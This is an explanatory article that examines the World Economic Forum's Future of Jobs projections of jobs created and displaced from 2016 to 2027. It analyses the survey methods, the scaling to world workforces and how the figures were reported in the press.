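# The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs estimates of jobs displaced and created

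## The employer survey and its first projections, 2016 to 2020

In its Future of Jobs reports, the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting, estimates how many jobs will appear and disappear over roughly the next five years. The Forum published the first report in January 2016 and has released a new one every two or three years since. The latest, from 3 December 2026, projects 217 million jobs created and 128 million displaced by 2032. The Forum asks employers about every large force acting on their workforce, including ageing populations and geopolitics, so the totals cover more than the effects of robots or artificial intelligence, although journalists often quote them as forecasts of those effects.

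### The survey and its terms

The survey began as an online questionnaire in the first half of 2015. The Forum targeted 2,450 companies: the 100 largest employers in each industry, the 50 largest in each target country, and some fast-growing smaller firms. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016), 371 replied, about 15%. Nearly half of the people who answered were chief human resources officers, and another third held board or top executive posts.

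Employers answered questions about the trends changing their industry, how employment in particular occupations would change by 2020, what skills those occupations would need, and how their company planned to respond. The answers are expectations, and the Forum acknowledged this by saying it hoped for trend data that would be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong". In 2018 the Forum changed the central question, asking employers to estimate what share of their workforce held growing, stable and shrinking roles, and what those shares would be at the end of the period.

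Suppose employers in an economy with 1,000 jobs expect 120 new jobs to appear and 80 existing ones to disappear. Jobs created are then 120, jobs displaced are 80, and the net change is a gain of 40. Structural churn, a measure the Forum uses in its later editions, is jobs created plus jobs displaced as a share of current jobs, which here is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Displacement does not necessarily mean unemployment, since a clerk whose job disappears may retire or move into one of the new jobs. A nurse who changes hospitals for better pay adds nothing to churn, because no job has appeared or disappeared.

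The totals also depend on how finely one divides jobs into categories, which matters a great deal when comparing the first edition with the second. Suppose 50 of the new jobs and 50 of the vanished ones are in office work. Someone who counts by broad job family will cancel these out and report 70 created, 30 displaced and churn of 10%, though the net change is still 40.

### 2016: a net loss of five million

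In the 2016 edition, the Forum estimated changes in employment by job family. It estimated that 7.1 million jobs would be lost between 2015 and 2020 and 2 million created, a net loss of 5.1 million. Office and administrative jobs made up two thirds of the losses, at 4.76 million, and manufacturing jobs made up most of the rest. Computing and mathematical jobs were expected to grow fastest, but by only 405,000, because few people worked in them at the start of the period.

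Readers can reproduce these totals from the Forum's tables. The Forum multiplied the number of people in each job family by the average change employers expected. For the 96.9 million office workers, an expected decline of 4.91% gives the projected loss of 4.76 million jobs. The same calculation reproduces the figures for other families.

The Forum labels the percentages as compound growth rates for 2015 to 2020, and its appendix explains them as steady annual rates. But an annual fall of 4.91% would remove about 21.6 million office jobs in five years, far more than the published count. Either the percentages are mislabelled five-year changes, or the published count covers only one year. The first explanation seems more likely, but the ambiguity is a reason not to rely on the job totals, which the Forum offered only as an illustration.

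The count also covers only part of the global workforce. The survey covered 13 countries and two regional groups, in South-East Asia and the Gulf, with a combined 1.86 billion workers. China accounted for 770 million of them, but the Forum had no comparable occupational data for it. The published headcounts by job family add up to 1.08 billion, roughly the total without China. Farming, transport, hospitality and several other families have a headcount but no projected change. The 12 families with a projected change employed about 516 million people.

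Only 7% of respondents put artificial intelligence among the top trends for their industry. Respondents expected it to have a limited negative effect on jobs before 2020, and saw geopolitical volatility as a far bigger threat. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), suggested a larger role for AI by tying the five million figure to the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's name for the combined advance of AI, robotics, biotechnology and related fields.

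Critics read the number the same way. A set of slides from March 2017, on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2017), lists the projection among forecasts that are "either inconsequential or wrong", on the ground that five million jobs lost to "AI-robots" would be 0.25% of all jobs. The same slide is on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank (ITIF (2017)). The net loss is indeed small, about 1% even of the 516 million workers in the job families with a projection. But attributing it to AI and robots is a mistake, because the total covers every trend the employers considered, and on average they expected robotics to add jobs.

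### 2018: from 313 companies to the world

Two years later, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* projected that 75 million jobs would be displaced and 133 million created by 2022, a net gain of 58 million. The earlier report had projected a net loss, with about a tenth as many jobs displaced. The 2018 projection was based on responses from 313 companies with just over 15 million employees, and the country analysis covered 20 economies.

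On average, the surveyed employers expected shrinking roles to fall from 31% of their workforce to 21%, emerging roles to rise from 16% to 27%, and stable roles to stay at 48%. The Forum first applied these expectations to the surveyed companies as a group, estimating that they would have 0.98 million fewer jobs in shrinking roles and 1.74 million more in emerging roles.

The World Economic Forum explained in a footnote how it scaled the survey results up to the world. It took the UN's International Labour Organization figures for worldwide non-agricultural employment in 2018 and the projection for 2022. It reduced both to the part that large businesses employ, using estimates from the World Bank, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Eurostat, and then applied the shares from the employer survey. The published totals for jobs displaced and created are each about 76 times the number in the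 sample, so the sample's 15 million employees represent roughly 1.16 billion worldwide. This method works only if large companies outside the survey change in the same way as those that answered it.

The 2018 estimates were higher than those from 2016 partly because they covered more workers. The workforce behind them roughly doubled, from 516 million to 1.16 billion, which explains a factor of two. The Forum also changed how it counted jobs. In 2016, a lost clerk's job and a new office manager's job in the same job family cancelled out, but in 2018 the Forum counted shrinking and growing roles separately and included both in the totals. That change alone could have raised both numbers even if employers' expectations had stayed the same.

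It could not turn a net loss into a net gain. More optimistic employers may have done that, or a different set of companies. A third possible cause is growth in total employment, which entered the calculation through the ILO's projection for 2022. A fall of ten percentage points in one group of roles and a rise of eleven in another leave a net gain of one point, or about 12 million jobs on a base of 1.16 billion, but the published gain is 58 million. Employment growth probably explains much of the difference. If so, a good part of the "net positive outlook" was a forecast of a growing world workforce that had little to do with the survey.

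The Forum told readers to treat the estimates "with caution" and described the two totals as one set from a range. Little of this reached the public. The Forum's press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), described a "robot revolution" that would create 58 million net new jobs, although the Forum's analysis also credited rising middle classes and demographic change. BBC News, in *WEF*, reported that robots would displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million, and added that others saw no guarantee that the lost jobs would be replaced.

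Andy Oram (2018), in *The future of work goes beyond the predictions*, objected that the World Economic Forum had limited its research to a narrow range of the workforce. The Forum had acknowledged this in its appendix, which excludes small and medium-sized firms and informal work. The exclusion is large, given a World Bank estimate the Forum had cited in its 2016 edition that roughly half of the world's working population are small farmers or self-employed people in low-productivity work such as street vending.

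### 2020: a survey taken during the pandemic

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), the third edition, estimated that 85 million jobs would be displaced and 97 million created by 2025. It covered 26 economies and drew on 291 companies, which together employed 7.7 million people, about half as many as in 2018. The Forum collected the answers between January and September 2020. Only 24% had come in by 23 March, so most respondents were planning their workforce during lockdowns, and the Forum warned that some might not yet have understood how the pandemic would affect them. The end date is also slightly uncertain, because the appendix describes questions about the period up to 2024, while the headline estimate is for 2025.

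The gap between the employers' answers and the published net change is even wider here. Employers expected shrinking roles to fall by 6.4 points, from 15.4% of the workforce to 9%, and emerging roles to grow by 5.7 points, from 7.8% to 13.5%. Those shares alone imply a small net loss, but the Forum published a net gain of 12 million jobs. If it scaled the shares as it had in 2018, its totals for jobs displaced and created fit a workforce that grows from about 1.47 billion to 1.57 billion, and that growth accounts for the entire net gain.

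News reports, including one in the NZ Herald, compared the new totals with those of 2018, as did the Forum, which wrote that "job creation is slowing while job destruction accelerates". The employers' answers clearly show the slowdown in creation, but the acceleration is much harder to find in them. In 2018 employers expected shrinking roles to lose ten percentage points of the workforce, and in 2020 they expected a loss of 6.4. The totals also differ in scope. The 2018 figures represented large firms worldwide over four years. The World Economic Forum's *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025*, the chapter on the new projection, applies its totals to the 15 industries and 26 economies in the study.

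By then scholars were questioning job-loss forecasts in general. In *Robo-Apocalypse cancelled?*, Leslie Willcocks (2020) argued that all such studies left out a dramatic increase in the amount of work to be done, and that ageing populations and skills shortages might leave the world with too little labour. In the abstract, Willcocks calls claims of net job loss exaggerated and promises eight qualifications to them. The first, as the economics blog Conversable Economist summarises it in *Cancelling Plans for a Robo Apocalypse* (2020), is that forecasters confuse jobs with the tasks that make them up.

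Willcocks was criticizing the whole literature, and his points only partly fit the Forum's work. The Forum asked employers about their workforce directly, so it did not have to convert automated tasks into lost jobs, and employers who expected more business could include that in their answers. Of its first three projections, only the 2016 one showed a net loss. In *Robo-apocalypse cancelled?*, a commentary on the article, Klein and Watson-Manheim supported the attempt to reframe the debate but asked Willcocks for deeper and sharper arguments, and thought his style undermined his credibility.

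### Testing the projections against employment data

The end years of all three projections have passed, but the projections are hard to check against the ILO's estimate of total world employment, the obvious benchmark. The projected net changes are small compared with the world's workforce, which the Forum put at more than three billion people.

| Edition | Period | Displaced | Created | Net change | Net change as a share of 3 billion workers |
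|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million | −0.2% |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million | +1.9% |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million | +0.4% |

Comparing a projection with the ILO's total for world employment can show that the projection was not absurd, but very little else, because the total includes farmers, street vendors and workers at small firms, whom the survey leaves out. If the total rose by more than 58 million between 2018 and 2022, population growth could explain the increase. If it rose by less, the shortfall could be entirely among people the Forum did not set out to cover.

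Single occupations provide a better test of the projections. In both 2018 and 2020, the Forum named data entry clerks and payroll clerks as shrinking roles and software developers and data analysts as growing ones. National statistical offices count people in most of these jobs. The Forum offered some evidence of this kind in 2020, citing US employment data for 2007 to 2018 that pointed to nearly 2.6 million displaced jobs in roles such as filing clerk, data entry keyer and administrative assistant. This matches what employers said about office work in 2015. But the decline was already under way when the Forum first surveyed them, so predicting that it would continue was fairly safe. A harder test is whether the decline sped up after 2015, and by how much.

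For some roles, later headcounts could not show whether the Forum was right. In 2016 it wrote that customer service jobs would become obsolete. In its 2018 edition it listed customer service workers as both a new role and a redundant one, noting that demand might fall in one industry and rise in another, so almost any later headcount would fit one of its statements.

The totals for jobs created and jobs displaced have no official counterpart. Statistical offices count how many people hold each kind of job, so comparing one year with the next gives only the net change. If banks close 100 teller posts and open 60 new ones, the count shows 40 fewer tellers. No one records whether a post disappeared because of cloud computing or appeared because of a growing middle class. Those attributions come only from the executives who answered the survey.

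The pandemic struck in the last year of the first projection and halfway through the second. In the autumn of 2020, a columnist wrote in Gulf News' *Stop this knee-jerk reaction to counting future job losses* (2020) that it was too early to say whether the 2016 estimate had been correct or how COVID-19 had changed the balance between people and machines. The employment figures for 2020 have since been published, but they include the effects of lockdowns that no personnel chief had in mind in 2015, and no one can separate out those effects cleanly enough to test the forecast.

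## The 2023 report: 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created

In spring 2023 the World Economic Forum projected a net loss of jobs for the first time since 2016. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2023* projected that 69 million jobs would be created and 83 million lost between 2023 and 2027, among the 673 million employees it covered. That is a net loss of 14 million jobs, or 2%, and structural churn of 23%. The Forum based these estimates on a survey of 803 companies with 11.3 million workers, conducted between November 2022 and February 2023.

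### The occupations behind the totals

Clerical work accounts for the largest losses. Employers expected 25% to 35% less demand for cashiers and ticket clerks, data entry clerks, bookkeeping and payroll clerks, and secretaries. From this, the Forum estimated that there would be 26 million fewer jobs in record-keeping and administrative roles. Without those losses, the net loss of 14 million jobs across the covered workforce would be a net gain of about 12 million.

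The Forum also wrote that data entry clerks, secretaries, and bookkeeping and payroll clerks make up over half of all expected job losses. This does not fit its figures, since the 26 million expected losses are only 31% of 83 million, even with cashiers included. The claim might hold for a smaller total, such as the combined net losses of the occupations that shrink overall. The 83 million is larger because it also includes jobs that some employers expect to cut in occupations that others expect to expand. For example, almost as many respondents expected to need fewer mechanics and machinery repairers as expected to need more, but the occupation still had an expected net gain of 1.9 million jobs.

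The Forum projected about 3 million more agricultural jobs, mainly for equipment operators. It also projected 3 million more jobs for vocational and university teachers and 2 million more for drivers of heavy trucks and buses. It urged caution about the farming and teaching projections because the survey had too few answers from education providers and from the kinds of organisation that employ many farm workers. It expected jobs for AI and machine learning specialists to grow fastest, by 40%, but this would add only a million jobs.

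In separate questions, employers said whether each of 16 macrotrends would create or displace jobs at their company. Investment in the green transition had the most positive balance, followed by wider use of environmental and social standards, then more local supply chains. Slower economic growth had the most negative balance. The share of companies expecting it to displace jobs was 44 percentage points higher than the share expecting it to create them. Twelve of the 16 trends had a positive balance, and so did every technology on the Forum's list except two kinds of robot.

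These answers are compatible with a net loss of jobs because each company counts equally, whether it expects to add ten jobs or cut a thousand. The Forum also did not use them to calculate the 69 million and 83 million figures. When it attributes the decline of clerical jobs to digitalisation and automation, it is inferring a cause from two separate sets of answers.

### How the Forum calculated the totals

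Each company chose occupations from a list and sorted them into growing, stable and declining groups. It did this once for jobs that employed a large part of its workforce and once for small, specialised roles, which made six groups of up to three occupations each. The company then estimated each group's share of its workforce at the time and in 2027. Because each estimate covered a whole group, if a company put both cashiers and secretaries in the same declining group, the Forum could not tell which it expected to lose faster.

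For each occupation, the Forum added up the changes in share across all the companies that had named it, and divided the sum by their current shares:

net change = (sum of increases − sum of decreases) ÷ sum of current shares

Companies that called the occupation stable count towards the current shares but not the changes, which pulls the result towards zero. To calculate churn, the Forum added the decreases instead of subtracting them.

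The Forum explained its averaging most fully in the appendix to the next edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, when it asked companies for rates of growth and decline instead of future shares. For each occupation, it took a simple mean of the growth rates from respondents who expected growth, did the same for those who expected decline, and used zero for those who called the occupation stable. It then weighted the three figures by the number of respondents who gave each answer. The Forum does not mention, in either the 2023 or the 2025 appendix, giving more weight to companies with more employees.

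Suppose, for example, that ten companies name the same occupation, and it makes up 10% of the workforce at each. Three companies expect its share to rise to 14%, five expect it to fall to 6%, and two expect no change. The increases add up to 12 percentage points, the decreases to 20 and the current shares to 100, so the occupation gains 12% and loses 20% of its jobs. If it employs 10 million people, that means 1.2 million jobs created, 2 million displaced and a net loss of 800,000. The 2025 averaging method gives the same result, because three in ten companies expect 40% growth, which averages to 12% across all ten, and five in ten expect a 40% decline, which averages to 20%.

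Now suppose one of the three growing companies has 500,000 employees and the other nine companies have 1,000 each. The large company plans to add 20,000 jobs in this occupation, while the five shrinking companies plan to cut 200 between them. Employment in the occupation would rise by 39% across the ten companies, but the formula would still give a fall of 8%. The 2023 report's minimum company size was 100 employees, so a company that small could count for as much as a multinational. Counting companies equally would be fine for describing the average company, but the Forum multiplied the result by numbers of workers.

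The Forum took those numbers from the ILO, whose occupational groups are broader than the survey's. Where one ILO group covered several of the survey's occupations, the Forum divided the group's employees among them according to how often respondents had named each one. How often respondents name an occupation is a rough guide to how many people work in it. The questionnaire specifically asked about small roles of strategic importance, so a specialism that many companies named may be assigned more workers than it actually has.

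The head counts matter as much as the percentages. Dividing the Forum's projected change in jobs by its percentage change gives the approximate number of employees it must have used:

| Occupation | Expected net change | Change in jobs | Implied employees in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly and factory workers | −5% | −2 million | 40 million |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | +12.5% | +2 million | 16 million |
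| Car, van and motorcycle drivers | −4% | −0.6 million | 15 million |
| Agricultural professionals, mainly equipment operators | +30% | +3 million | 10 million |
| AI and machine learning specialists | +40% | +1 million | 2.5 million |
| Information security analysts | +31% | +0.2 million | 0.6 million |

A decline of 5% among factory workers removes twice as many jobs as growth of 40% adds among AI specialists.

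The 69 million jobs created are 10.25% of 673 million, and the 83 million lost are 12.33%. The difference is a net loss of 2.1%, and the sum is churn of 22.6%. The Forum's press release, available from eTrade for all in *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), gives growth of 10.2% and decline of 12.3%. The growth figure suggests that the number of jobs created was slightly under 69 million before rounding.

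The calculation leaves out overall growth or decline in employment. Shares of a workforce always add up to 100%, so a company that plans to hire 20% more people in every occupation will report no change, as will one that plans to cut every occupation by 20%. Respondents considered slower economic growth the biggest threat to jobs, but if they took the question about shares literally, the totals would not include the effect of a slump that hit all occupations equally.

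The 2023 projection is also hard to compare with the 2020 one. The net gain in the 2020 report probably came from expected growth in the world workforce, whereas in 2023 the Forum used only current head counts. The swing from a net gain to a net loss is therefore poor evidence that employers had become more pessimistic.

### A sample without a margin of error

The surveyed companies employ 11.3 million people, or 1.7% of the covered workforce. On average, each company's answers represent about 840,000 employees. A small sample can be accurate if it is chosen at random, which is how pollsters can describe a country of many millions with a thousand interviews. If the Forum had drawn its 803 companies at random, the margin of error for a simple yes-or-no question would be about 3.5 percentage points.

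The Forum distributed the survey through its own network and regional partners, which in 2025 included business schools, employers' federations and government agencies. It asked the partners to target leading national and multinational companies, chosen by revenue or number of employees. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for US pollsters, classifies online participants recruited through personal networks as a nonprobability sample in its guide to best practices (AAPOR 2022). In such a sample, nobody knows how likely any given company was to take part.

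A margin of error measures how much results would vary from one random sample to the next, so it has no clear meaning here. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a set of reporting rules, requires estimates of sampling error for probability samples. Some online pollsters publish a "credibility interval" for other kinds of samples, but AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) warns that this is not the margin of sampling error the public knows. The Forum could calculate how much its respondents differ from one another, but that would not show how they differ from companies that never answered.

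The companies that responded may well differ from other companies. Those in touch with the Forum or a business school might be more international or keener on new technology, and a company in the middle of layoffs might not want to answer questions about its workforce. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the totals. In the 2023 appendix, the Forum gives the number of responses but not the number of companies its partners approached, so readers cannot work out a response rate.

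The net loss is especially sensitive to errors of this kind because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If 10% more jobs were created and 8% fewer were displaced than estimated, both figures would be about 76 million and the net loss would disappear.

The figures for single occupations are based on even fewer answers. Each of the 803 companies could name at most 18 occupations, for a maximum of 14,454 answers. The Forum published results for over 100 occupations, so each had an average of fewer than 145 answers, even if every company named all 18. It published results only for occupations that met its "statistical criteria", which the appendix does not specify.

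### The employees in the count and those outside it

The ILO data that the Forum used covered 820 million employees. The Forum left 147 million of them, or 18%, out of its estimates because too few companies had answered questions about their occupations. If these workers had followed the same pattern as the rest, the totals would have been 84 million jobs created and 101 million displaced. But there is no particular reason to expect this, because many of them work in sectors where the survey reached too few companies.

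The 820 million are less than half of the world's employees, whom the ILO estimates at 1.739 billion after filling gaps in national data. The head counts leave out China, India and Indonesia, but companies operating in those countries influenced the percentages that the Forum applied to workers elsewhere. In China, for example, employers expected jobs for data specialists to grow by about 45%, compared with 30% to 35% worldwide.

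The Forum wrote that extending its estimates beyond the 673 million would require "unfounded assumptions", though it said readers could use the larger ILO totals for rough estimates. Applying the same survey answers to all 1.739 billion employees gives 178 million jobs created and 214 million displaced. The choice of workforce can change the totals more than any plausible change in employers' expectations. This matters when comparing them with the 2025 report, which covers a workforce of 1.18 billion.

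The companies surveyed also do not match the workers counted. The Forum said its report did not cover small enterprises, the public sector or informal work. The ILO's category of employees is much wider. The World Economic Forum's *User guide* defines them as people in "paid employment jobs" with a written, oral or implicit contract, whatever the size of their employer. In the 2023 appendix, the Forum does not mention limiting the ILO's totals to large businesses, as it had in 2018, so it seems to have applied larger companies' expectations to workers such as cashiers in family shops and teachers in state schools.

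The Forum's defence is that it set out to represent the plans of global businesses, particularly large ones. It argued that questions about adopting technology and its effect on staffing are most relevant to companies that employ many people. This is a fair defence of asking large employers and of publishing the percentages as a record of their answers. It is a weaker defence of the job totals, since many of the 673 million workers do not work for large companies. Even for large companies, the percentages are representative only if the companies that answered resemble those that did not.

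Employers' plans can also be poor forecasts. In the 2020 survey, companies estimated that machines performed about 33% of business tasks and expected this to reach 47% by 2025. In the 2023 survey, the estimate was 34%, and the Forum noted that automation had been slower than the earlier respondents expected. The two surveys did not cover the same companies, which could hide some real change, but a one-point increase in about two and a half years is far behind the expected pace. The 2023 respondents predicted 42% by 2027.

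The Forum said its estimate of the net loss was "subject to a high degree of uncertainty" and should not be treated as comprehensive, but it also described the result as a contraction of global labour markets by 14 million jobs. The US news outlet The Hill repeated the global claim in *World Economic Forum expects 14M fewer jobs in five years*, reporting that the Forum predicted this loss for "global labor markets". The estimate covered about a fifth of the world's 3.3 billion workers.

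## The 2025 report: 92 million jobs displaced and 170 million created

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) projected that 170 million jobs would be created and 92 million displaced between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million in a covered workforce of 1.18 billion. Less than two years earlier, the Forum had projected a net loss of 14 million. For the 2025 report, it surveyed 1,043 employers with 14.1 million workers, starting in May 2024. The appendix gives the survey's end as August in one place and September in another, while the introduction dates the survey to "late 2024".

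Clerical workers, including cashiers and administrative assistants, were again expected to lose the most jobs. Farmworkers were expected to gain 35 million jobs, by far the largest effect on the net result. Delivery drivers, building workers, shop salespeople and nurses were also among the occupations with the largest expected gains.

| | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Companies surveyed | 803 | 1,043 |
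| Minimum size of target companies | 100 employees | 500 employees |
| Employees in the ILO data | 820 million | 2.18 billion, or 2.76 billion with an estimate for China |
| Covered workforce | 673 million | 1.18 billion |
| Jobs created | 69 million (10%) | 170 million (14%) |
| Jobs displaced | 83 million (12%) | 92 million (8%) |
| Net change | −14 million (−2%) | +78 million (+7%) |
| Structural churn | 23% | 22% |

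Churn hardly changed. Employers expected about as much upheaval as before, but far more of it consisted of new jobs.

### How much the larger workforce explains

The workforce covered by the report grew by 75% between the 2023 and 2025 editions. If the 2023 percentages had applied to the 2025 edition's 1.18 billion employees, the totals would have been about 121 million jobs created and 145 million displaced, for a net loss of 24 million. The larger workforce raises both totals, but it does not explain the change from a net loss in the 2023 edition to a net gain in the 2025 edition.

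The expected rate of displacement fell by more than a third, from 12.3% of the covered workforce to 7.8%. The total rose from 83 million to 92 million only because the Forum applied the rate to more people, so comparing the totals would wrongly suggest that employers expected to cut more jobs than before. Applied to the 2023 workforce of 673 million, the 2025 percentages would give about 97 million jobs created and 52 million displaced.

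The net gain comes from the rates, but an overall rate can change even when employers' expectations for each occupation stay the same. Suppose employers expect clerks' jobs to shrink by 20% and nurses' jobs to grow by 10%. A workforce with equal numbers of each would shrink by 5%, while one with three nurses for every clerk would grow by 2.5%. Between 2023 and 2025, the Forum changed both the mix of occupations in its count and the questions it asked employers.

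### The ILO data and the missing Chinese workers

In 2023 the Forum used ILO data that left out China, India and Indonesia. In the 2025 appendix, it mentions only China as missing, so the newer data presumably include India and Indonesia. The total without China is 2.18 billion.

That number is suspiciously high. In 2023 the World Economic Forum put the number of employees worldwide, including China, at 1.739 billion, and the world cannot have gained hundreds of millions of employees in two years. The most likely explanation is that the newer data also cover self-employed people and family workers, at least for some countries. The Forum's descriptions conflict. It says in the appendix that it used data on employees "rather than general employment", but in the chapter on jobs it calls the 1.18 billion a subset of the ILO's "total employment data".

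The Forum filled the gap for China with a multiplier based on China's share of world employment. The published totals imply a multiplier of about 1.27, so the Forum adds 27 workers in China for every 100 the ILO counts in an occupation elsewhere. This assumes that China has the same mix of occupations as the other countries in the data. In 2023, the Forum had called this kind of assumption unfounded.

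Without the multiplier, the covered workforce would be about 930 million, with 134 million jobs created, 73 million displaced and a net gain of 62 million. The multiplier scales every occupation by the same factor, so removing it would leave the percentages unchanged and the net change positive. The estimates for single occupations are more vulnerable to error. If China has relatively more factory workers and fewer farm labourers than the other countries, the Forum has added millions of workers to the wrong occupations and applied the wrong expected growth rates to them.

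The survey also covers a smaller share of the larger dataset. In 2023 the Forum had enough answers for occupations that employed 82% of the workers in its ILO data. In 2025 the figure was 43%, which left out 1.58 billion people. Each company's answers now represent about 1.1 million workers on average, up from 840,000 in 2023.

### A questionnaire with more room for growth

In 2023 companies could name up to six growing occupations and six shrinking ones. The 2025 questionnaire allowed up to ten growing occupations but only five shrinking ones. Companies could list up to five main roles each as growing, declining or stable, plus up to five growing roles that were small but strategically important. The questionnaire no longer had a place for small roles that were stable or shrinking.

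This could push the results upward. Suppose six banks each employ a few paralegals, and three expect those jobs to grow by 20% while three expect them to shrink by 20%. In 2023 all six could have reported this, and the answers would have cancelled out. In 2025 the first three could list paralegals as a small growing role, but the other three could list them only as a main role. If they left paralegals out, the result would be 20% growth.

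The effect on the totals may be modest, since many specialised occupations employ few people. But a role that is small within one company can be very common worldwide. A bank may employ only a few drivers, for example, while many people drive for a living elsewhere. The Forum could measure the effect by recalculating its results without the small growing roles, but it reports no such check in the appendix.

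The change from workforce shares to growth rates probably matters more. A company that planned to expand every occupation equally could not show that growth in 2023 but could report it directly in 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier questions missed growth of this kind. In the 2023 survey, 22% of companies planned to hire significantly more permanent staff and only 13% planned to reduce their workforce significantly, yet the 2023 report still projected a net loss of jobs. Part of the later gain may therefore be expansion that employers already expected in 2023 but could not report as a change in shares.

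Some expectations did change. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* projected a net decline of 4% for car, van and motorcycle drivers, but the 2025 report listed them among the occupations with the largest expected gains. Graphic designers moved from moderate expected growth to just outside the ten fastest-declining occupations, which the Forum suggested might reflect generative AI. The economic outlook had also improved by the 2025 report, as inflation had eased and world unemployment was at 4.9%, its lowest since 1991.

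Employers estimated that people working alone did 47% of tasks, technology did 22%, and people and technology together did 30%, according to the World Economic Forum. They expected these shares to be almost equal by 2030, mostly because technology would take over work from people. The Forum pointed out that these are shares of the work, and the total amount could grow. People could therefore do a smaller share and still have as many jobs.

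The Forum did not publish a version of the 2023 estimate using the 2025 method, so it is impossible to tell how much of the swing came from more optimistic employers and how much from the new questions. The two estimates are also harder to compare because they used different samples of companies, neither of which the Forum chose at random.

### Thirty-five million farm jobs

Farmworkers account for 45% of the projected net gain. The Forum says that more than 200 million people do this work, about a sixth of the workforce the report covers, so the expected growth is at most about 17%. Without farmworkers, the net gain would fall from 78 million jobs to about 43 million, or a little over 4% of the remaining workers.

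In 2023 the Forum urged caution about a projected gain of 3 million farm jobs. In 2025 it projected a gain almost twelve times as large and did not repeat the warning in its chapter on jobs.

There is good reason to doubt that the surveyed employers represent these workers. The Forum aimed the survey at companies with 500 or more employees, and it says the report does not cover small enterprises or the informal sector. A plantation company with 2,000 labourers may have a good idea of how many it will need in 2030, but its plans may have little in common with those of a family that works a few hectares and hires a neighbour at harvest.

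The Forum says it counts employees because the companies it surveys employ people formally. But the ILO's category of employees includes many casual farm labourers. And if the 2.18 billion includes self-employed people, some of the 200 million may be farmers working their own land. The Forum was still surveying the narrow range of the workforce that Oram had criticised in 2018, but it now applied the answers to far more people outside that range.

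Small errors in the expected growth rate would also matter, because each percentage point among 200 million farmworkers adds 2 million jobs. If their numbers fell as fast as the Forum expects them to rise, the projected net gain across all occupations would be only about 8 million. Farming usually employs a shrinking share of workers as countries grow richer, so a projection of rapid growth needs stronger evidence than the plans of large companies. In the 2027 report, published in December 2026, farmworkers again had the largest projected gain, but it was down to 12 million, according to CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026).

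The Forum's explanation of the farm jobs is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. It says efforts to adapt to climate change and reduce carbon emissions are driving the increase. Yet it estimates that these two trends together will add fewer than 9 million net jobs across all occupations, about a quarter of the gain among farmworkers alone. Losses in other occupations could in principle offset a larger gain on farms, but the Forum also credits the same trends with net growth in building work.

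The rest of the projection has a similar gap. The Forum published net effects for 21 trends, including AI, which it expected to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. These net effects add up to about 42 million jobs, which leaves 36 million of the projected net increase of 78 million unexplained, although the Forum attributes both job creation and displacement to macrotrends.

### The caution and the press release

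The Forum acknowledged in its chapter on jobs that the 1.18 billion workers were only part of the ILO's total. It wrote that conclusions about them "should not be treated as comprehensive" and offered insights on "selected segments of the global workforce". This fairly describes what the Forum measured, and it had given a similar caution in 2023.

The World Economic Forum was much less careful in its press release for the *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), which announced that 170 million new roles were "set to be created" and put "78 Million New Job Opportunities by 2030" in the headline. The release omitted the size of the covered workforce, the assumption about China, and the exclusion of small firms and informal work. In the report's key findings, the Forum did say it was extrapolating from employers' predictions, but it still described the result as a share of "today's total jobs".

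The limited coverage is most misleading in the percentages. According to the press release, job disruption will equal 22% of jobs by 2030. The 262 million jobs created or displaced are 22% of the covered workforce, but only about 8% of the jobs held by the world's 3.3 billion workers. The survey gives no estimate for jobs outside the covered workforce, but *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) repeats the figure as 22% of the "current global workforce".

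The Forum seems to have made the same substitution in writing about training. It said that if the global workforce were 100 people, 11 would be unlikely to get the training they would need by 2030, and that this meant over 120 million workers were at risk of redundancy. Eleven percent of the world's workers would be about 360 million people, while 11 percent of the covered workforce is about 130 million.

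## The 2027 report and AI's share of the totals

The World Economic Forum published the sixth edition of its jobs report on 3 December 2026. *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* projects that 217 million jobs will be created and 128 million displaced by 2032, a net gain of 89 million, or 6%. More than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers answered the survey, compared with 1,043 employers with 14.1 million workers for the 2025 report.

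The new projection depends much less on farming. Agricultural workers gain 12 million jobs, down from 35 million in the 2025 report, and their share of the net gain falls from 45% to 13%. Outside farming, the net gain rises from about 43 million jobs to 77 million. No obvious change in world farming over two years explains such a drop, which is another reason to doubt the earlier figure.

*One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) reports that construction workers gain 10 million jobs and nurses 8 million. Cashiers lose 11 million, and stock-keeping clerks and administrative assistants lose 5 million each. Employers also expect 22% fewer web developers and 16% fewer software testers.

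The Forum's headline findings do not include the survey dates, the size of the covered workforce or any changes in method, but the workforce can be estimated from the net gain of 89 million jobs. The Forum describes this gain as 6% of "today's total employment". CFi.CN describes it as a share of covered employment, which makes more sense, because 6% of the world's 3.3 billion workers would be about 200 million jobs. If so, the covered workforce is about 1.5 billion people (1.4 to 1.6 billion, allowing for rounding), compared with 1.18 billion in the 2025 report.

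Much of the increase in the totals probably comes from counting more workers. The 2025 rates applied to 1.48 billion workers would give about 214 million jobs created and 116 million displaced. The new projection is almost the same for jobs created and 12 million higher for jobs displaced. Employers seem to expect about the same rate of job creation as before and a slightly higher rate of displacement.

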